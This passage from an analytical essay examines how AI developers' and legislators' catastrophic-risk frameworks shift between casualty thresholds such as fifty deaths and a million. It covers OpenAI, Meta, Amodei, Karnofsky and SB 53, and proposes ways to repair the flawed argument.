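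Most published tests measure whether a chatbot will help, not whether its help makes a difference. In July 2026, the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models with almost 2,400 requests based on real terrorism cases. LBC's *AI chatbots pose 'national security threat', warns expert* reports that about a third of the responses gave significant help. One measure was whether a chatbot provided more than a quick Google search would. This is closer to measuring what AI adds, but it compares the information available to attackers, not their success.

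The organisation's second round, in October, covered 162 models. According to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*, only two of the 134 it ranked passed, both Anthropic's, and the worst were publicly downloadable models with their safeguards removed. A developer can't suspend the users of such models or report them to the police, so monitoring no longer offers protection.

The Euronews article describes another test, by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, in which Anthropic's Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its responses. Claude was the only system to do so consistently. Discouragement could reduce attempts, but the test did not measure whether it changes anyone's mind.

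None of this shows that AI has made conventional attacks much deadlier, and the low tolls are some evidence that it has added little so far. But a modest effect would be very hard to detect. If AI increased the number of attacks with at least fifty deaths by 10%, Clauset and Woodard's rate would rise from 26 a decade to about 29, and chance alone often produces a larger change.

### How long an exclusion lasts

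A developer can reasonably leave vehicle attacks out of its most demanding tests today, because people already carry them out without expert help and there is no good evidence that models have changed this. But that decision is based on comparing current models with other resources available now. A truck can kill fifty people whatever the result of that comparison, so the remaining list does not include every route to mass harm.

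Meta says that it may add outcomes to its list or remove them, and that it "cannot claim to have anticipated all potential threat scenarios". Its *Frontier AI Framework* based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. The newer framework mainly uses whether a model would "substantially contribute" to one, and keeps the older phrase for part of its highest level. In the invented example, the pathogen attack already has a 0.01% chance of success without AI, so a model that raises this chance tenfold does not uniquely enable the attack and could pass under the older wording, but the increase could easily count as a substantial contribution under the newer one.

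Models that can act for a user may add more to conventional attacks than models that only give advice. Better protection could also increase AI's contribution. If cities made vehicle attacks much harder, for example, fewer would succeed without AI, so its help with planning might make more difference. More people might also attempt attacks, and a negligible contribution to each attempt could then add up to a large one.

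OpenAI says it reviews its tracked categories periodically and when it learns significant new information. But a developer that never tests an excluded route is unlikely to learn much about it, and could fail to notice that AI's contribution was growing. The developer could occasionally have experts compare the plans people make with and without a model. This would cost far less than an eight-week laboratory trial and would give some evidence of whether the exclusion is still justified.

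## Where arguments about few routes change the threshold

An argument changes the threshold when it uses one casualty threshold in its premises and another in its conclusion. The mistake is easy to miss because the same word, usually "catastrophic", can stand for both numbers. In its plainest form, the argument runs:

1. Only a few routes can kill a million or more people.
2. Testers checked the model against all of those routes and found that it gives no meaningful help.
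3. So the model does not help anyone kill a million or more people.
4. So the model poses no catastrophic risk, where "catastrophic" means more than fifty deaths.

Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2 if the tests were good enough, but line 4 does not follow from line 3. Many routes can kill fifty people but not a million, and nobody tested the model on those. If *L* is the set of routes tested, lines 1 and 2 establish that *R*(1,000,000) ⊆ *L*, but line 4 requires that *R*(50) ⊆ *L*.

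In the invented example of routes A and B, an assessor who tests a model only against route B covers more than 99.99% of the events that kill a million people, but only about 1% of those that kill fifty.

Line 4 can also fail for routes that are on the list. A test designed around a million deaths measures how much a model helps with a very difficult task. A model that is useless to someone trying to start a pandemic might still help someone kill sixty people with an agent that doesn't spread.

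The argument does work in the other direction, from fifty deaths to a million, but its premise is then much harder to establish.

Replacing each "catastrophic" with a number is usually enough to expose the mistake. A critic can show that a text makes this mistake only if the text gives both numbers. Many texts give one or none, so the fair criticism of them is that they are vague.

### Nuclear and radiological weapons in OpenAI's framework

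OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets its threshold at more than fifty deaths or $1 billion. It groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons under one heading, but the top two of the three capability tiers under that heading mention only chemical and biological threats.

OpenAI gives reasons for treating the other two kinds differently. Building a working nuclear weapon takes considerable expertise, much of the information is classified, and there are physical barriers, such as the need for fissile material and specialised equipment. OpenAI adds that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

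These reasons mostly don't apply to radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Such weapons need neither fissile material nor a classified design. There are other obstacles, such as government controls on strong radioactive sources, but OpenAI doesn't discuss them.

A radiological weapon might not reach OpenAI's threshold for deaths. No attacker appears to have killed fifty people with one, and the 1987 accident at Goiânia, Brazil, among the worst involving a radioactive source, killed four people and contaminated about 250. But a radiological weapon could plausibly reach the financial threshold, because decontaminating part of a city could cost more than $1 billion even if nobody died. Radiological weapons may therefore belong on the list because of the damage they do to property, and the difficulty of building a nuclear bomb is no reason to leave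 them off.

OpenAI's analysis is unfinished, which is a less serious fault than a false conclusion. It appears to change the threshold, because the barriers protect against a weapon that could destroy a city, while the framework starts at fifty deaths. But OpenAI attaches no death toll to nuclear weapons and doesn't conclude that the radiological risk is small. It promises to keep developing threat models for both nuclear and radiological risks and to consult national security bodies about how to assess them.

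The argument that there are few routes is weak in how it groups them. At a threshold of a million deaths, an assessor can safely group nuclear and radiological weapons, because radiological weapons would drop off the list anyway. At fifty deaths or $1 billion, radiological weapons need their own entry and account of the barriers. A lower threshold can therefore require narrower categories as well as a longer list.

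OpenAI's preference for biological tests over chemical ones comes closer to a real change of threshold, because it suits a threshold of millions better than one of fifty. Still, OpenAI says it builds safeguards against both biological and chemical threats. Under the Preparedness Framework, it lets biological results set the level for chemistry. OpenAI doesn't specify whether it also does this under the governance framework. If it does, it is using a shortcut suited to the higher threshold to reach a conclusion at the lower one.

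### Amodei on biology

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for concentrating on biology because of how many people it could kill. He starts by observing that large-scale destruction requires both motive and ability. People with the skill to release a plague usually have careers and a lot to lose, so very few of them want to, while most people who would like to kill at random lack the skill. A powerful model could supply that skill and so remove a protection that society has relied on without planning to.

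Amodei uses the same casualty threshold throughout his argument. His premise is that some biological agents could kill millions of people if someone made a determined effort to spread them. He concludes that there is a serious risk of a major attack within a few years of such help becoming widely available, with casualties "potentially in the millions or more". Axios included that figure when it quoted the passage, so people who read only the news report could also tell what scale he meant.

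He mentions smaller attacks without claiming that his argument covers them. He writes that a disturbed loner can already carry out a school shooting, and that attackers have already used language models, though not with biology. He also doesn't claim to list every route, since he thinks one more dangerous than biology may emerge.

He gives cyberattacks less space partly because they are much less likely to kill people, and certainly would not kill on the scale of biology, and partly because defenders may be able to keep up. The first reason is good at a threshold of millions, but it would not be enough under a definition that starts at fifty deaths or $1 billion, because a cyberattack can cost billions without killing anyone.

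Amodei thinks the best objection to his view is that few attackers may have the patience for a process that takes months, and that they may not want to use a weapon that could infect them. He replies that this is flimsy protection because one attacker would be enough. People who disagree about how likely such an attacker is can still agree on the threshold.

He also supports SB 53 and the RAISE Act, whose threshold is now more than fifty people killed or seriously injured. Someone worried about millions of deaths can reasonably support such a law, because a rule that covers biological attacks with more than fifty casualties also covers those with a million. But a weapon's inability to kill millions does not justify leaving it out of a rule that starts at fifty. Anthropic's draft bill also starts at fifty and omits chemical weapons, but Anthony Cimino did not give this reason for the omission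 when he defended the draft in public. A reader who explained the omission that way would be changing the threshold themselves.

### Karnofsky's threshold in dollars

Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) measures harm in money. A tripwire capability is one that a developer should have strong safeguards for before a model acquires it. Karnofsky looks for threats with a "nontrivial" chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a "substantial" chance of causing more than $10 billion. If "nontrivial" meant 1% and "substantial" meant 10%, both conditions would imply an expected loss of at least $1 billion.

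At the $20 million per person implied by SB 53, Karnofsky's two amounts correspond to 5,000 and 500 people. His threshold is therefore well above California's but far below millions of deaths.

One of his tripwires is the ability to guide a non-expert through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. He argues that the damage could be very high, citing Covid-19, which cost the world economy trillions of dollars. That is good evidence about contagious diseases but weak evidence about chemical weapons, which don't spread from person to person. OpenAI's framework also supports a category covering both kinds of weapon with a reason that fits only one.

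This change of threshold is harmless, because anything that can cause trillions of dollars in damage can also cause $100 billion. Karnofsky also limits the tripwire to weapons that could plausibly cause catastrophic damage, so it would exclude a chemical weapon that could not.

His case for a tripwire on software vulnerabilities shifts the threshold in a different way, from the total damage of a catastrophe to the damage per year. He cites an estimate that the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 caused $10 billion in damage, and argues that if the tools behind it became much more common, damage could reach tens of billions of dollars a year. Twelve unrelated attacks in a year, each causing $2 billion in damage, would total $24 billion, although none would pass his original threshold alone. He may regard a year of such attacks as one catastrophe, which would be reasonable, but he doesn't say so.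 Since the shift adds a route to his list, it can't make a model look safer than it is. He also concedes that the case for high damage is probably weaker here than for some of the other risks.

He finds the damage from political persuasion hard to quantify, but includes the tripwire because the harm seems large enough to make it a credible addition. His threshold therefore depends partly on judgement.

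Karnofsky does not conclude that a model below all his tripwires is safe. He calls the list non-exhaustive and recommends a formal exercise to list and classify every plausible threat. He also leaves out some threats for reasons unrelated to the number of routes, including that cheap measures would remove the danger. With fraud, for example, he suggests that banks might improve their defences before the losses became too large. A route missing from his list could therefore still cause great harm.

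### How often the mistake occurs

Two other texts that focus on biology also avoid the mistake. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers bioweapons and cyberattacks the most worrying near-term weapons because they depend heavily on software, could do great damage and are becoming easier to acquire. It ranks the dangers but does not argue that a model is safe. GovAI keeps to its single scenario and names anthrax as a threat that needs separate analysis. Anthrax hardly ever spreads between people, so an assessor could easily overlook it if the threshold were millions of casualties, but not if it were fifty.

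| Text | Scale in the reasons | Scale in the conclusion | Change of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on nuclear and radiological weapons | No death toll | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion | Not shown |
| Amodei on biology | Millions of deaths | Millions of deaths or more | No |
| Karnofsky on chemical and biological weapons | Trillions of dollars | More than $10 billion or $100 billion | No, but the evidence covers only contagious disease |
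| Karnofsky on software vulnerabilities | Tens of billions of dollars a year | More than $10 billion or $100 billion in a catastrophe | No, but a yearly total replaces a single event |
| GovAI on epidemics | One kind of epidemic | The same kind of epidemic | No |

None of these texts contains the four-line argument, and clear published cases of it seem scarce. Most people who want to concentrate on biology are arguing about which danger deserves the most attention, and they don't need a complete list to rank dangers, so it would be unfair to present the mistake as a habit of theirs.

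The mistake is more likely when someone combines two documents, each of which may be sound. For example, a company reports clean results on biology, a law defines catastrophic risk as more than fifty casualties, and an official or a journalist treats the results as evidence about the law's threshold. This is more likely to happen when a company applies the same tests under two different thresholds, as OpenAI largely does, because a reader can't tell from a test result which threshold it supports.

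### Truck attacks and millions of deaths

Critics of short lists can make the same mistake in reverse. They might argue that lists of routes to a million deaths are incomplete because none includes trucks, even though a truck killed more than fifty people in the Nice attack. That attack shows only that a complete list of routes to fifty deaths must include trucks.

Killing a million people at eighty deaths per attack would take 12,500 attacks, or about 34 a day for a year. On Clauset and Woodard's curve, terrorist attacks of all kinds with at least fifty deaths happened only two or three times a year. A critic could reasonably answer that the total matters more than the size of any one incident, but would then need to argue that AI could multiply attacks several thousandfold, a claim the truck example alone doesn't support.

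A more modest version of the criticism is that if the makers of a list overlooked something as familiar as a truck, they may have overlooked other things too. This has some force against people who claimed their list was complete at a threshold of fifty casualties, but none against those who chose a threshold of a million, because they left trucks out on purpose.

An article in TIME criticises a short list without making this mistake. It argues that AI companies concentrate too much on a lone terrorist with a virus. Explosives, chemical weapons and biological agents that don't spread between people involve different technical steps, so tests about pandemics are a poor substitute for tests about them. The article calls these "lesser" threats that could still kill, so it doesn't equate them with a pandemic. It also argues that states and terrorist groups receive too little attention. That criticism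 also applies at a threshold of millions, because such groups could pursue the listed routes with far more money and skill than one person has.

At a threshold of a million deaths, famine and conventional war are better examples than trucks of routes the list may be missing. Both have killed millions, and neither has its own entry on RAND's list. Autonomous drones are another candidate. Amodei imagines swarms of millions or billions of them, controlled by AI, that a state might use as an army to seize power or crush dissent. He discusses them in a separate part of his essay from biological attacks, because he thinks the main danger comes from the strongest actors when the aim is power and from small actors when the aim is destruction.

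A drone swarm is a conventional weapon, but it fits the rule in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* that a cause of global harm must start large, copy itself or coordinate. It could kill a million people through coordination, as human armies have. A list limited to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would omit it, and so would tests based on that list. Nobody has shown that such a swarm is feasible, but the example involves deaths on the scale the threshold covers.

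### Three ways to repair the argument

The easiest repair is to delete line 4. The developer then claims only that its model does not help anyone kill a million or more people. That claim covers no attack in the terrorism record, including those of 11 September 2001. It would also not be enough for SB 53, which covers attacks with the listed weapons that cause more than fifty casualties. The developer would still have to defend line 1 by explaining why its model could not help to start a large war or a famine.

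A developer can instead keep the threshold of fifty and stop claiming that its list of routes is complete. It would then conclude only that the model gives no meaningful help in causing that level of harm through the routes tested. GovAI followed the same principle when it studied one scenario and left the others for separate analysis. The developer could no longer call the model safe overall, because it would not have measured the risk from unlisted routes. It could reduce that unmeasured risk by adding tests for explosives, firearms, fire and vehicles, as the TIME article recommends for explosives. But such tests would seldom give a clean result, because any competent assistant can help a little with planning almost anything.

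The most ambitious repair adds the premise that, for every untested route that can kill more than fifty people, the model adds very little to what people could do without it. If the tests on the listed routes are also strict enough for a threshold of fifty, the developer can conclude that the model adds little to the risk of an incident on that scale.

Amodei's essay gives a reason to believe this premise. Shootings take little skill, so a lack of skill is not what prevents most of them, and a model that supplies skill should change less there than in biology. This seems right about ability, but it doesn't cover motive. Amodei notes that mass murderers tend to copy one another, so one style of killing becomes common and another fades without any change in technology. If conversations with a model influenced this imitation, attacks could increase without anyone becoming more skilled.

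The main drawback of this repair is the evidence it requires. Suppose a developer is willing to accept one additional attack per century that kills at least fifty people. Such attacks have historically happened about 2.6 times a year, so the developer would have to show that its model increases their number by less than 0.4%. No plausible test could detect an effect that small, so the developer would have to rely on judgement or accept a much larger increase.

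Estimates disagree even for biology, which researchers have studied far more closely. Amodei reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested models might be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gave a lower estimate, with a range that includes doubling but not tripling. The two measured different things, so both could be right. Nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate for vehicle attacks.

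A developer also has to recheck the premise as models change. When OpenAI judges a model's risks acceptable under its governance framework, it records the justification and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. A developer that excludes vehicle attacks could do the same. One condition might be the first well-documented case in which a model made a conventional attack much deadlier. OpenAI also treats a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what it can do. On that assumption, a developer should sometimes retest a model that hasn't changed, because its users may have found better ways to use it.

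These repairs are compatible. A developer could make a firm claim about a million deaths and a separate, more tentative one about fifty. The only drawback is that a single reassuring sentence could no longer cover both.

### Is the legal number only a trigger?

Defenders of laws such as SB 53 can reply that a low threshold only determines when certain duties begin. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, but that figure isn't meant to explain how money laundering works. A legislature can likewise set a threshold of fifty casualties without claiming anything about how mass deaths happen. A safety team bound by those rules can still worry mainly about events with millions of casualties.

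This succeeds as a defence of the legislatures. Amodei describes SB 53 and the RAISE Act as transparency laws, a place to start while evidence accumulates about how likely and how severe the risks are. He expects more precise rules later if the evidence supports them, and says that in Anthropic's experience with its own policy, lines that seemed important beforehand often turned out to be silly. He treats thresholds as provisional, so he is not using them as premises about physics.

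A low trigger can help even people mainly concerned with much larger events. On Clauset and Woodard's curve, there are about 66 terrorist attacks with at least fifty deaths for every one with at least a thousand, so an investigator who starts at fifty has many more cases to learn from. The benefit depends on smaller events having similar causes to larger ones, so investigators would learn almost nothing about pandemics from a vehicle attack that kills sixty people.

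Besides triggering reports, the figure of fifty helps determine which risks a developer must assess under SB 53 and when the government could suspend a model under Anthropic's draft bill. In OpenAI's framework, it helps define the risks the company weighs before release. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

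The reply also doesn't justify line 4. A developer that announces "no catastrophic risk" at the legislature's number is making a claim about every route the word "catastrophic" covers, whereas the legislature made no claim about mechanisms when it set the number. The developer can avoid this mistake by adopting the law's list along with its number. "No catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it" could be true of a model that makes vehicle attacks easier, because the definition leaves out nearly all such attacks by people. A lawyer would probably approve of that wording, but most other readers would think it meant the model could not help anyone kill fifty people.
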